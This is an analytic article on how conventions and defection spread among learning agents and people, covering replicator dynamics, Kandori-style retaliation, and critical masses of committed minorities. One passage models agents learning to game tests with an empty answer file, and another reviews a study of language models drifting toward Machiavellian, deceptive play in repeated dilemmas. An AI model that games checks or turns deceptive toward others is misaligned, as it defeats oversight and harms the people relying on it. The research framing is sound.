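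For the A hub to switch, several tie-breaks in a row would have to favour B when the hubs meet. The A hub would also have to try B by chance in enough of those meetings to learn that B brings a payoff. If it met one of its outer contacts in between, A would gain strength again. Villatoro and colleagues judged this extremely unlikely, even with a quarter of all actions chosen at random. The two groups are cohesive in Morris's sense, and when both conventions give equal payoffs, a group can keep its convention if its members have more than half their contacts inside it.

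The stalemates were easier to break when only the agent that started a meeting learned from it. A hub then learned once per round, and not each time an outer contact approached it. Villatoro and colleagues also tried weighting rewards by the partner's number of contacts, which gave hubs more influence over each other. The weighting sped up agreement on scale-free networks, but it didn't remove the sub-conventions in networks where all hubs had similar numbers of contacts and both agents learned from each meeting.

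By contrast, agents on Delgado's scale-free networks agreed almost as fast as those on complete networks. These agents learned by a different rule, and their rewards depended only on the current meeting. Delgado also measured the time to only 90% agreement, so the results wouldn't reveal a remaining group of up to 10% with its own convention. Villatoro and colleagues required 100% because they had seen populations switch to the other convention even after 90% had agreed.

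### From one learner to a population

Simulations of this kind can miss rare outcomes, so *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms*, by Brooks, Iba and Sen, works out what happens on average. Each agent has a probability of driving on the right. When two agents meet and choose the same side, each agent's probability of choosing that side again rises by a fixed step c. When they choose different sides, both become less likely to repeat their choice.

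Let p be the average probability of choosing the right. Both agents choose it with probability p², and their probabilities then rise by 2c in total. Both choose the left with probability (1 − p)², which has the opposite effect. After a mismatch, one agent's probability rises by as much as the other's falls. The average total change per meeting is therefore

2c(p² − (1 − p)²) = 2c(2p − 1)

When the split is exactly even, neither action tends to gain, but any lead grows exponentially. With 100 agents and steps of 0.01, the lead doubles about every 1,700 meetings, or 35 meetings per agent. Every agent uses both actions from the beginning, so the growth doesn't start from a small group of adopters. An observer might see little change for a long time while the lead is small.

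Brooks and colleagues proved that, with random pairs, such a population can settle only when every agent always chooses the same side. The side depends partly on chance. In their simulations, populations that began with an average probability of choosing a given side between 40% and 60% ended up on the initially less likely side in at least about 1% of runs. When agents with a weaker preference for an action also changed that preference in smaller steps, this range narrowed to 49–51%.

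A slightly different learning rule leads to an equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose an agent plays B with probability p. After each round it moves towards the action it just played, by a fraction of the remaining distance equal to θ times the payoff, where θ is small. If B earns b, then p rises by θb(1 − p). If A earns a, then p falls by θap. The agent plays B with probability p and A with probability 1 − p, so the average change per round is

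p × θb(1 − p) − (1 − p) × θap = θp(1 − p)(b − a)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for populations in which successful types have more offspring. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin established the link between this kind of learning and the equation in 1997. Here, actions become more common because agents repeat those that have brought them payoffs, not because agents reproduce or copy one another.

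If all agents have the same p in the game with payoffs of 2, 3 and 0, then a is 2(1 − p) and b is 3p, so the average change is θp(1 − p)(5p − 2). This is negative when p is below 40% and positive when p is above it, which gives the familiar tipping point. When B is rare, agents try it less and less, so its share shrinks exponentially, whereas a value learner with a fixed exploration rate keeps trying B forever.

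Q-learners need one more term. Suppose they choose B more often the higher its estimate is compared with A's, so that the logarithm of the odds of playing B is s times the difference between the estimates. If both estimates move towards their average payoffs at rate α, the share x of B play follows

dx/dt = αx(1 − x)[s(5x − 2) − ln(x/(1 − x))]

The part with 5x − 2 is the replicator equation again. The logarithm represents exploration, which pulls the population towards an even split. With s at 1.47, x stays constant at about 10%, 25% and 99%, the same three levels as under the logit rule with 5% mistakes. A slower learning rate delays the change but doesn't move these levels.

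The equation assumes that all agents have the same estimates and update their estimates for both actions equally fast. In practice an agent updates only its estimate for the action it has just used, so its estimate for a rarely used action lags behind. Agents also have different estimates because they have met different partners. Hu, Leung and Leung (2019) therefore derived an equation for how the estimates are distributed across a very large population, in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of the others.

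### Discovery without transmission

In the replicator equation, a convention's advantage depends on how many others follow it. A shortcut that pays regardless has the same advantage at every level of adoption. Suppose an empty answer file earns 3 and honest work earns 2, whatever other agents do. The average change is then

θp(1 − p)(3 − 2) = θp(1 − p)

This has the same form as the simplest equation for contagion, λp(1 − p), although no agent affects any other. Each agent cheats more often after its own attempts are rewarded, which gives it more chances to learn from cheating. An exponential adoption curve is therefore not evidence of transmission. If all agents start by trying the empty file in 1% of tests and θ is 0.0002, cheating doubles about every 3,500 tests at first and reaches half of all tests after about 23,000.

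The result holds only if agents learn in small steps. If θ were 0.1, every honest test would reduce an agent's chance of trying the empty file by 20%. If that chance started at 1%, about 95% of the agents would never try it, and cheating would stall even though its payoff is higher. An agent that learns quickly can settle on honest work before it discovers the flaw.

Value learners with a fixed exploration rate don't get stuck this way. Suppose a learner's estimate is 2 for honest work and starts at 0 for the empty file. The table gives the number of attempts the learner needs before it prefers the empty file, and the average number of tests this takes if it splits its exploration evenly between the two actions.

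| Learning rate | Attempts needed | Tests at 10% exploration | Tests at 20% exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 220 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 2,200 | 1,100 |

If agents need only one attempt to adopt the shortcut, each agent that hasn't yet switched has the same chance of doing so on every test, so adoption is fastest at the start, whereas needing several attempts makes the adoption curve S-shaped. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 10% exploration, about 95% of agents switch between their 110th and 370th test. With a learning rate of 0.01, most switch between their 1,800th and 2,600th test, which is a much narrower range relative to how long they take. Slow learners can therefore appear to switch all at once even if they have no contact with each other. These times don't depend on the number of agents.

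Many deep reinforcement learners adjust the scores from which their neural network computes its probabilities. In the basic version of this method, policy gradient, the average change in p is proportional to p²(1 − p)² times the payoff difference. While the shortcut is rare, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Reaching 50% takes about eight times as long from 1% as from 10%, compared with about twice as long under the replicator equation. Agents that learn separately can therefore also produce a long wait followed by a sudden rise. The speakers in the neural populations of Toquebiau and colleagues learn in a similar way.

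Developers sometimes train many agents through one shared network. A payoff to one agent then changes the behaviour of all of them, so the agents aren't learning only from their own payoffs, even if they never observe one another. Sharing a network also makes it harder to interpret the habits of agents that train together. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020), simulated vehicles learned road rules when their perception was noisy and traffic was dense. The benefit of some rules, such as leaving a fast lane free, depends mainly on how many other drivers follow them, while other rules, such as keeping a safe distance, can help a driver whatever the rest do.

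### Memory, learning rate and exploration

Forgetting can help a population agree. In trials with 100 agents, Shoham and Tennenholtz checked after 800 meetings, or 16 per agent, whether more than 85% had chosen the same action. This happened in 3,010 of 4,000 trials when agents kept complete memories, and in 3,298 of 4,000 when they erased their memories each time they switched actions. Old meetings reflect a time when the population was more evenly divided, so an agent that weighs them equally with recent ones is slow to detect which action is ahead.

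Very short memories also slowed agreement, because agents had too few meetings to judge by. The best memory covered the population's last 200 to 300 meetings, of which each agent had taken part in four to six. When memory was kept in this proportion to population size, populations of different sizes came close to the theoretical limit on speed. Agents that reconsidered their actions less often agreed more slowly. Those that waited more than about 100 meetings between decisions did better when they used only what had happened since their last decision.

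For a value learner, the learning rate determines how quickly old payoffs lose their influence. With α = 0.1, the last seven payoffs from an action make up about half of its estimated value. Those payoffs span about seven rounds if the agent uses the action in 95% of rounds, but about 140 if it uses the action in only 5%. An agent that rarely uses B may therefore keep avoiding it long after its partners have switched to it.

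A long memory makes an existing convention slower to change. In the model by Shymanski and colleagues, an agent adopts whichever state was more common among its neighbours over the current step and a number of earlier ones. If all its neighbours switch at once, an agent that remembers four earlier steps follows after three steps, and one that remembers twenty follows after eleven. These agents see their neighbours' states, but an agent that adds up its own payoffs has the same inertia. Villatoro and colleagues also found that longer memories slowed agreement among their Q-learners. They attributed this to their reward rule, which gave smaller rewards to agents with longer memories, so the result may not apply to other reward rules.

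Agents that explore more notice sooner when their partners have changed, but they also coordinate less reliably. If everyone follows the same convention and explores 10% of the time, about 9.5% of meetings end in a mismatch, rising to about 22% at 25% exploration. Agents that explore less once they have settled avoid most of these mismatches, but they rarely try the alternative and may miss a better convention that their partners have already adopted.

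## How one defection spreads by retaliation

Defecting always earns a higher payoff in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so agents that learn from their own payoffs may gradually learn to defect even if no other agent has done so first. Defection can also spread among agents that would otherwise have kept cooperating, if each agent whose partner defects then defects on its later partners.

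Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that a community can sustain cooperation even if each agent knows only its own experience. In his model, agents meet in random pairs and can't recognise each other. Each agent cooperates until one of its meetings ends without mutual cooperation, and defects against every partner from then on. Most of the partners it punishes are innocent, because it can't tell which agent cheated it.

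### Doubling every round

Let c be the share of agents still cooperating. A cooperator remains one after the next round only if its partner is also a cooperator, which has a probability of about c. The share after the round is therefore about c × c, or c². With one defector among 1,024 agents, the share still cooperating after t rounds is roughly

(1023/1024)^(2^t)

While defectors are rare, nearly every one of them meets a cooperator, so their number doubles each round. About 3% of agents defect after five rounds, 63% after ten and 98% after twelve. After thirteen rounds, the formula gives an average of less than one cooperator.

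Squaring is an approximation for large populations. *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) uses the exact probability that a defector meets a cooperator, which is (N − k)/(N − 1) with k defectors among N agents, and shows how to calculate the average time until everyone defects. In a group of four, one defector becomes two after the first round. In each later round, the two defectors meet each other with probability 1/3, and the number of defectors stays the same. Otherwise each meets a cooperator and all four defect from then on, which takes 2.5 rounds on average from the start.

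Under Kandori's strategy, a single defection always leads to the complete collapse of cooperation, because no agent ever returns to cooperating. In the SIS model, a seed can drop its behaviour before passing it on.

### How much forgiveness stops the spread

Suppose that after each round, every agent that would otherwise defect in the next one returns to cooperation with probability f. If d is the share of defectors, the share in the next round is

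(1 − f)(2d − d²)

While d is small, this is about 2(1 − f)d, so defection dies out if f is above 1/2. If f is below 1/2, defection grows exponentially at first, and the share of defectors then settles at (1 − 2f)/(1 − f). This is a discrete-time version of the SIS equation. The chain of retaliation from a single defector dies out early with probability (f/(1 − f))², because the defector and its first victim must each either forgive or start a chain that dies out.

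| Chance of forgiving per round | Growth factor | Resting level | Chance that one defection dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 75% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 33% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0% | 100% |

If f is between 1/3 and 1/2, defection grows exponentially at first but stalls before it reaches half the population. At f = 0.6, one defection leads to an average of four more.

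### Collapse as a threat

The threat of this collapse can keep agents cooperating, because an agent that defects loses the benefits of later cooperation. Suppose that in each round two agents earn 1 each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round the game continues with probability δ, so future payoffs matter more when δ is higher.

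If δ is 0.93, the game lasts 14.3 rounds on average, so an agent in a cooperating population expects to earn 14.3. If one of 1,024 agents defects from the start, it earns 2 from each cooperator it meets and nothing from other defectors. It can expect to meet about 7.1 cooperators, so it also expects to earn about 14.3. The threat of retaliation therefore deters defection when δ is above 0.93. In a fixed pair, where the only partner retaliates at once, a δ of 0.5 would be enough. In a population of a million, the required value rises only to about 0.965, because cooperation takes only about ten more rounds to collapse.

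The threat works only if cheated agents want to retaliate, and they may not. Pei (2023, *Lecture 16*) points out that an agent cheated in the first round may prefer to keep cooperating, because this slows the collapse. Suppose defecting on a cooperator yields only 1.2. Two agents, the cheater and its victim, are now due to defect. If the victim retaliates, there will almost certainly be four defectors in the following round. If it cooperates once more, there will be three, which delays the collapse by about 0.4 rounds. For a very patient agent that can get 1.2 per round from the remaining cooperators, the delay is worth about 0.5, while retaliating gains only 0.2.

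Not retaliating is risky because the next partner could be the cheater again, but in a population of 1,024 the chance of that is one in 1,023. The loss from being cheated would therefore have to be around 300 to make retaliation worthwhile. Kandori's theorem requires a large loss for this reason, and Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

In some games, retaliating doesn't benefit an agent even in the short run. Pei's example is buyers deciding whether to trust sellers. After one seller cheats a buyer, the buyer gains nothing by distrusting the next seller, who is probably honest, so the simple strategy can't support honest trade. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) shows that agents can still sustain cooperation in such games if they begin with a phase that builds trust.

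### Amnesties and mistakes

Kandori's strategy is also fragile, since one accidental defection ruins cooperation permanently. Glenn Ellison addressed both problems in 1994 by adding amnesties. As Pei explains, all agents see the same random number after each round, and if it falls in a certain range, they all return to cooperation together. Unlike independent forgiveness, an amnesty ends the spread however many agents are defecting.

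Amnesties also make agents more willing to retaliate. If punishment may soon end, a cheated agent gains less by slowing its spread. Ellison set the chance of an amnesty so that an agent in a cooperating population is just indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once someone has defected, one more defector makes less difference to the collapse of cooperation, so a cheated agent prefers to retaliate. If agents are patient enough, this works for any size of temptation or loss.

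If each of 1,024 agents defects by mistake once in a million rounds, the population produces a mistake about every thousand rounds. If an amnesty follows 5% of rounds, each episode of punishment lasts about 20 rounds, and everyone cooperates about 98% of the time. More frequent amnesties would shorten the episodes but weaken the threat. In the example where defecting on a cooperator has a payoff of 2, δ multiplied by the chance that punishment continues must stay above 0.93. Individual forgiveness has a similar trade-off. At f = 0.6, defection stops spreading so quickly that the original defector will hardly ever suffer from it.

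Ellison also showed how to do without the public random number. Agents can treat rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and retaliate only within the game in which someone cheated them. A single defection then affects one round in ten. Agents give less weight to each game's future because its rounds are so far apart, and amnesties have the same effect. But without amnesties, mistakes eventually end cooperation in all ten games, so this version keeps average payoffs high only if mistakes are very rare.

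Agents that always defect are a harder problem than occasional mistakes, because they restart the spread of defection after every amnesty. Pei notes that an agent that believes many others always defect may have no reason to resume cooperation.

### Experiments with people

In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested whether strangers would sustain cooperation in practice. In their main sessions, groups of 14 students played a prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round after each one. Duffy and Ochs chose the payoffs so that Kandori's strategy could sustain full cooperation in groups of up to 30. Some students kept the same partner throughout a game, while others got a random partner every round.

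Cooperation in the first round was similar, at 48% with fixed partners and 43% with random ones. Over all rounds it averaged 55% with fixed partners and 7.5% with random ones. It rose with experience in the fixed pairs and fell in the random ones. When Duffy and Ochs switched groups from fixed to random partners, cooperation collapsed at once, and it recovered just as readily in groups that switched the other way. With random partners, groups of six cooperated no more than groups of 14.

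This collapse fits Kandori's strategy, but it doesn't show how far a single defection would spread, because more than half the students defected in the first round. If the rest had followed the strategy, the share cooperating would have been squared each round, falling from 43% to 18% and then to 3%. Adoption thresholds could also explain the collapse. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked students how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves in a single game. Between 21% and 50% of each group said they would never cooperate, and the median answer among the others was eight. People with such thresholds would stop cooperating when they expected too few others to cooperate, even if nobody had cheated them.

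Everyone in the random groups saw the random number that decided whether the game continued, so students could have used it to time amnesties. There is little sign that it helped them return to cooperation within a game. Cooperation did jump at the start of each new game, which everyone could also see, but the jumps became smaller as the few students who kept trying to cooperate gave up.

In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) found much more cooperation. Their groups had only four members, the chance of another round was 95%, and the temptation to defect was smaller relative to the benefit of cooperating. With these payoffs, Kandori's strategy needs a δ of only 0.443. Participants cooperated 59.5% of the time, and the rate rose with experience. In groups of 14 that played a single game, the rate was only 23.6%.

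Participants retaliated by cooperating less for at least several rounds after someone had cheated them. But about 40% of their actions didn't fit Kandori's strategy. After a round with exactly one defector, the strategy requires exactly two in the next. In Camera and Casari's data, two participants defected in only about a quarter of these cases, one did in more than half, and none did in about a sixth. On average, one defector was followed by about 1.1 defectors instead of two. This is only a rough measure of spread, because some of the later defections were probably new ones or the same person defecting again.

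Additional information increased cooperation only if participants could use it to treat individuals differently. Showing everyone's actions without names left cooperation at 58.6%, and people reacted far more strongly to a defection against themselves than to one they observed. When names were shown, cooperation rose to 81.5%, and participants mostly punished those who had cheated them while cooperating with the others. If people retaliate only against the defector, the defection does not spread to the rest of the group.

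Direct punishment worked in a similar way. When anonymous participants could spend 5 points to take 10 from their current partner, cooperation rose to 74.2%. Cooperators who punished a partner for cheating them cooperated in the next round 75.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who didn't punish. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the option probably let people retaliate without harming their next partner.

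### Language models in repeated dilemmas

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (May 2026), Chang, Luss and colleagues at IBM reported an effect among language models that they call misalignment contagion. They had three copies of a model play five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma or a related game. In each round the players exchanged short messages, then chose separately whether to cooperate with each opponent. The researchers ran more than 3,500 games with four models.

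Each player's character came from its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The default prompt described a competitive game player. The benevolent version added that the player values cooperation and honesty, and the malicious version included an instruction to win by any means, including deception. Chang and colleagues studied the default player against either two other default players or one benevolent and one malicious player.

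The researchers measured drift in 12 traits, such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism, using 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each trait. A model's score is the share of its answers that match the trait. The table shows how many percentage points the default player's Machiavellianism score changed from the start to the end of a game. The last two columns come from games with mixed opponents in which the researchers intervened before every turn.

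| Model | Default opponents | Mixed opponents | System prompt repeated | Prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial, especially with a malicious opponent. Qwen's score fell in both settings and gpt-oss hardly changed, so not all language models drift this way.

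Repeating the system prompt increased the drift in Llama and DeepSeek and reversed Qwen's improvement, although it was meant to counter models' tendency to pay less attention to the prompt as a conversation grows. Chang and colleagues argue that the prompt leaves out tendencies the model already has, such as agreeableness, so repeating it doesn't reinforce them. A simpler explanation may be that the default prompt begins "You are a competitive game player", so each repetition may make the model more competitive. The study didn't test repeating a neutral prompt, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

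Their proposed method adds those tendencies to the reminder. Before the game, the researchers identify traits on which the model scores above 85%, then follow the repeated prompt with statements that express these traits, for instance that it is important to treat people with kindness and respect. By their criteria, this did better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. But when Llama received the reminder on only about a quarter of its turns, its Machiavellianism rose by 39 points, about as much as without any intervention.

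These results probably overstate the benefit, because the reminders come from the same collection of statements as the questionnaires. A model that has just read that it believes in kindness is likely to give answers that match, regardless of how it would treat an opponent. The study reports who won the games but doesn't measure drift by the rate of defection. In three of the four models, the default player won more often with the added traits than with the repeated prompt alone, but with gpt-oss its win rate fell from 41% to 20%.

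### Retaliation, imitation or something else

Retaliation could explain why a malicious opponent makes the drift worse. In the paper's sample transcripts, default players retaliate only against the player who defected. In one, a Llama player warns the opponent that cheated it, then defects against that opponent in the next round while still cooperating with the third player. The players know who did what, so they can retaliate selectively, as Camera and Casari's participants did when they could see names. A few excerpts can't show how common selective retaliation is, but none of them shows the indiscriminate retaliation that spreads defection in Kandori's model.

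Imitation is also possible, since every player reads the malicious player's messages and sees every game's results. When the prompt was repeated, the overall trait profile of Llama's default player moved towards the malicious player's. But a victim that becomes more hostile could give similar answers without copying anyone, so the questionnaires can't distinguish imitation from retaliation.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the drift among three default players, none of which was instructed to behave badly. One of them may have defected first and set off the others. The games may also have encouraged antisocial answers, since the prompt stressed competition and one version of the prisoner's dilemma threatened to shut down the lowest-scoring player. A model that answers a questionnaire after such a game still has the whole exchange in its context and may simply continue in the role.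 That change would be in-context and would disappear once the history was removed.

Researchers could separate these explanations by letting a default player who is never cheated watch a malicious player cheat someone else. If the default player then behaved more antisocially, that would suggest imitation or an effect of the setting, and a control game without cheating would help to tell those two apart. Researchers could also move a cheated player into a game with new partners, keeping its history, and count how often it defects on them. Chang and colleagues started every game with fresh players, so they measured how one player changes but not whether it would pass the change on.

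## How large a committed minority must be

Agents that always defect can restart retaliation after every amnesty. In a coordination game, agents that never change can have a more lasting effect by moving a whole population to a new convention. A committed minority is a group of agents that keep to one behaviour whatever the others do, for instance because a developer has fixed their action. Ordinary agents that try a new convention usually go back to the old one if the new one lowers their payoff, but committed agents continue anyway, which permanently changes the payoffs of everyone who meets them. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that carries the rest past the tipping point.

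In the game with payoffs of 2, 3 and 0, B is the better choice once it makes up more than 40% of partners' play. Suppose a share c of the population always plays B, while the others follow A but play B in 5% of rounds because they explore. The total share of B play is c + 0.05(1 − c), which exceeds 40% when

c > 0.35/0.95

or about 37%. With 36% committed, A still pays the others slightly more, and they act much as they would if no agent were committed. With 38%, B pays slightly more. Each agent that switches then increases B's advantage for the rest, until all of them have switched.

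### About 10% in the naming game

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) found a much smaller critical mass in a version of the Naming Game with only two words. At first every ordinary agent knows only word A. The committed agents know only word B and never add or delete a word. Otherwise, as usual, a listener adds a word it doesn't yet have, and after a successful meeting both agents keep only the word spoken.

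Suppose a committed agent says B to an agent that knows only A. The listener now knows both words. It will delete B if it next hears A, and delete A if it next hears B. It may also speak before either happens, and half the time it will say B, so the new word can reach agents that have never met a committed one. Hearing B in two consecutive meetings is enough to convert an agent, even if nearly everyone it met before said A.

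Xie and colleagues derived equations for the average share of agents who know only A, only B or both words. With 5% of agents committed to B, these shares settle with about 89% of the population still knowing only A, 6% knowing both words and fewer than 1% converted to B alone. About 65% still know only A when the committed share is just below 9.79%, but just above that threshold this resting state no longer exists and A disappears completely.

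The time to full agreement on B grows with the logarithm of the population if the committed minority is above the critical mass, as in a simple contagion, but exponentially with the population if it is below. Any finite population eventually switches, because the state in which everyone knows only B is the only one it can never leave. But if the population is large and the minority is below the critical mass, the switch would take too long to matter.

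The 10% figure assumes a very large population in which anyone can meet anyone. It also assumes that an agent can hold both words at once and gives one up at no cost after a single success. Xie and colleagues consider the model suitable for behaviour that is cheap to change or that people change without deliberating. Other versions of the game give other figures:

- In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), where only listeners update their lists, the critical mass is about 7%.
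- If agents differ in how strongly they are committed, it lies between 10% and 40%, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017).
- It shrinks as the uncommitted agents' opinions become more diverse, as *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) found.

Changing the model's rules is more likely to shift the threshold than to remove it. In *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) added two adjustable parameters to the rules and still found that agents agreed quickly above a critical mass and exponentially slowly below it.

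### Planting a minority among people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people for ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's answer and didn't know who the partner was or how large the group was, so they had to learn from their own rounds.

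Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers all began entering a different one and continued until the end. They made up between 15% and 35% of the group. In the five groups where their share was at most 21%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups where it was 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

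Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold in this region. In their model, each person uses the name they heard most often in the last M meetings in which they were the listener. Earlier experiments on the same website suggested an M of about 12, which gives a predicted critical mass of 24.2% in a large population.

A minority can win in this model because each person remembers only a small sample of recent meetings. Suppose 25% are committed to the new name and nobody else uses it yet. By chance, about 3% of the others will have heard it in most of their last 12 meetings, if ties are settled at random. They start using it, which raises its share of the names people hear to about 28%. About 5% of the others then remember mostly the new name, and the process continues until everyone has switched. With 20% committed, the same process stops with fewer than 2% of the others using the new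 name.

Longer memories make such accidents less likely. The critical mass is just over 10% for a memory of four meetings and 40% for a memory of 100, and it stays below 50% however long the memory is. It also depends on the payoffs. If the new convention has twice the payoff of the old one, a minority of less than 10% is enough in the simulations. If the old convention has twice the payoff, a minority can still win, but it has to be larger.

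The experiment is good evidence that a critical mass exists among people in this setting, but weaker evidence about its exact size. In a group of 24, adding one confederate raises the minority's share by about four percentage points, so results from ten such groups can't distinguish a threshold of 22% from one of 25%. The sessions also averaged only about 45 rounds, and in simulations of that length, minorities slightly above the threshold often haven't finished converting the rest. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value.

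### Minorities that form by themselves

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports experiments without a planted minority. In 54 groups, most with 20 members, 1,020 students chose repeatedly between blue and green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then one person after another began to earn more from green, until everyone would have been better off if the group had switched. When paired students chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was larger for a student whose colour was rarer in the group.

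Let b be the extra reward for choosing green and p the largest possible penalty. The researchers calculated the tipping point as

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

If b is 40% of p, for example, the tipping point is 30%, provided the penalty is proportional to the share of people who choose the other colour. When a share q chooses green, a person who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then loses p(1 − q), so the expected loss is p(1 − q)². The expected loss from choosing blue is pq². The tipping point is where the difference between these expected losses, p(1 − 2q), equals b.

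All six groups with a tipping point of 30% switched to green, and five of the six with 23% did too. None of the six with 43% switched. In another six groups, members set the penalty themselves, which put the tipping point at 40% on average. Only one of these groups switched.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 25% in the naming experiment. The 25% is the share of people who would never change back, whereas Andreoni and colleagues' tipping points include everyone who has left the norm at a given moment, even those about to return. Whether enough people deviate to reach the tipping point also depends on what group members expect of each other. When the researchers kept the tipping point at 43% but let members state their preferred colour in a poll, five of six groups switched.

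### A single person among 327

Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, simulated a Naming Game in which a speaker says a word to a whole group. If every listener already has the word, the group agrees on it with a certain probability, and its members delete their other words. This probability represents how readily they give up old habits. If any listeners lack the word, the group doesn't agree, and those listeners add it.

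One simulation used records of face-to-face contact between 327 people at a French high school. A single committed person converted everyone in 95% of runs when groups that could agree did so about a third of the time, but had hardly any effect when such groups always agreed.

Agents that are reluctant to give up a word are easier to convert because they are also slow to delete a new word they have just heard, so they keep and repeat both words for longer. Without committed agents, strong reluctance leads to a lasting, roughly even mixture of the two words. Adding even one agent that constantly pushes for the same word can then decide the outcome. If agents are more reluctant still, they hardly ever settle on either word and the mixture persists. With 3% of agents committed, the minority took over when groups that could agree on a word did so 41% of the time, but the two words coexisted when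 such groups agreed 28% of the time.

The minority prevailed under a wider range of conditions when agents interacted in pairs or in groups of 40 than when they interacted in groups of five. The members of a larger group are less likely to all know the new word already, but each agreement converts more agents at once. Nobody has tested these predictions with people in groups of different sizes.

### Estimates from outside the laboratory

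*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* also found tipping points in populations of language models. It cites real-world estimates of the required minority that range from 0.3% to 40%. The high figures, 30% to 40%, are for the share of women in corporate leadership needed to change conventions about gender. Centola and colleagues describe these figures as hypotheses from qualitative studies, which couldn't vary the size of the minority while holding everything else constant.

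The low figures come from *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018), which traced 2,541 changes of spelling and wording through English and Spanish books published between 1800 and 2008. In its model, a share c of writers is committed to one form and always uses it. Where no academy or dictionary intervenes, all other writers choose between the forms in proportion to their current frequency. If the committed writers favour the new form, the old form's share therefore shrinks by a fraction c every year. For changes without such intervention, the fitted values of c were between 0.2% and 2%.

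This model has no tipping point. A committed minority of any size eventually wins, and its size determines only the speed. At 0.2%, the old form's share halves about every 350 years, and at 2%, about every 35. The estimates therefore don't show how many committed people are needed to overturn a convention that others have a reason to defend. In Amato and colleagues' analysis, the 0.3% is the share of writers committed to British spelling in American books, an unsuccessful minority, since American spelling won with the help of dictionaries.

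One of the Spanish cases also shows how hard it is to infer commitment from a spelling's rising use. The fit for "sólo" (only) implied that 2% of writers were committed to it. The Royal Spanish Academy dropped the accented form in 2010, and according to Ye and Zino, Spanish writers quickly returned to "solo" in the 2010s, after the period Amato and colleagues studied.

### Why no single percentage holds

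Much of the disagreement would remain even if every study used the same game, because the critical mass also depends on how the uncommitted agents choose. The table shows the critical mass when only this choice rule varies, with payoffs fixed at 2, 3 and 0 in a large population where anyone can meet anyone.

| How the uncommitted agents choose | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| They compare long-run average payoffs and play B 5% of the time to explore | 37% |
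| They play the best reply to their last 12 partners' actions | 14% |
| They follow the logit rule and play B 5% of the time when no partner does | under 2% |

Agents in the first row stay with A until B is better on average. Those in the second row act on small samples, so some happen to meet five or more B players in 12 meetings while B is still rare. In the third row, without committed agents, adoption of B settles at 10% and would have to reach 25% to keep growing. Committed agents raise the first level and lower the second, because more of the other agents then respond to them. When about 1.7% of agents are committed, both levels are 18%, and adoption keeps growing.

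The critical mass therefore depends on the payoffs, how much past experience agents use, how often they deviate and who meets whom. Researchers also define success differently. A designer who wants to know how many stubborn agents a population can tolerate would have to measure these factors in that population, since the 25% figure from experiments in which people named faces might be far too high or too low.

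### When committed agents move

Shymanski and colleagues let the committed agents, which they call influencers, move around a grid or a small-world network. Influencers always show the new convention, and in each step an influencer may swap places with a randomly chosen ordinary neighbour. Ordinary agents move only through these swaps. Each one follows the recent majority among its neighbours, or doesn't change if there is a tie.

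In runs of 200 steps with 100 agents, the threshold was between 28% and 40% when influencers stayed in place, and between 8% and 19% when they moved in 10% or 25% of steps. The threshold here is the share of influencers at which half the population, including the influencers, shows the new convention at the end of the run. If 35% of agents are influencers, they need to convert only about 23% of the others to bring the total to half. Centola and colleagues required more than half of the uncommitted members to adopt the new convention. By that standard, the thresholds for stationary influencers would be higher.

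Influencers start evenly spread over the network. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, an ordinary agent needs to see the new convention in three of them to adopt it, and in two to keep it. Influencers that can't move are therefore rarely close enough together to convert anyone. If they can move, several will eventually end up around the same agent and convert it, and that agent then helps convert its neighbours.

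Converted agents can switch back when the influencers leave, and adoption in the simulations did rise and fall. But no agent is committed to the old convention, so it cannot return once everyone has switched. A population that fluctuates but can get permanently stuck only at full adoption will usually end up there. This is why Shymanski and colleagues found that tipping became practically inevitable in many configurations if the runs were long enough. The measured threshold fell steadily as they extended the runs, so it is the share of influencers needed to succeed within a given time rather than a fixed tipping point.

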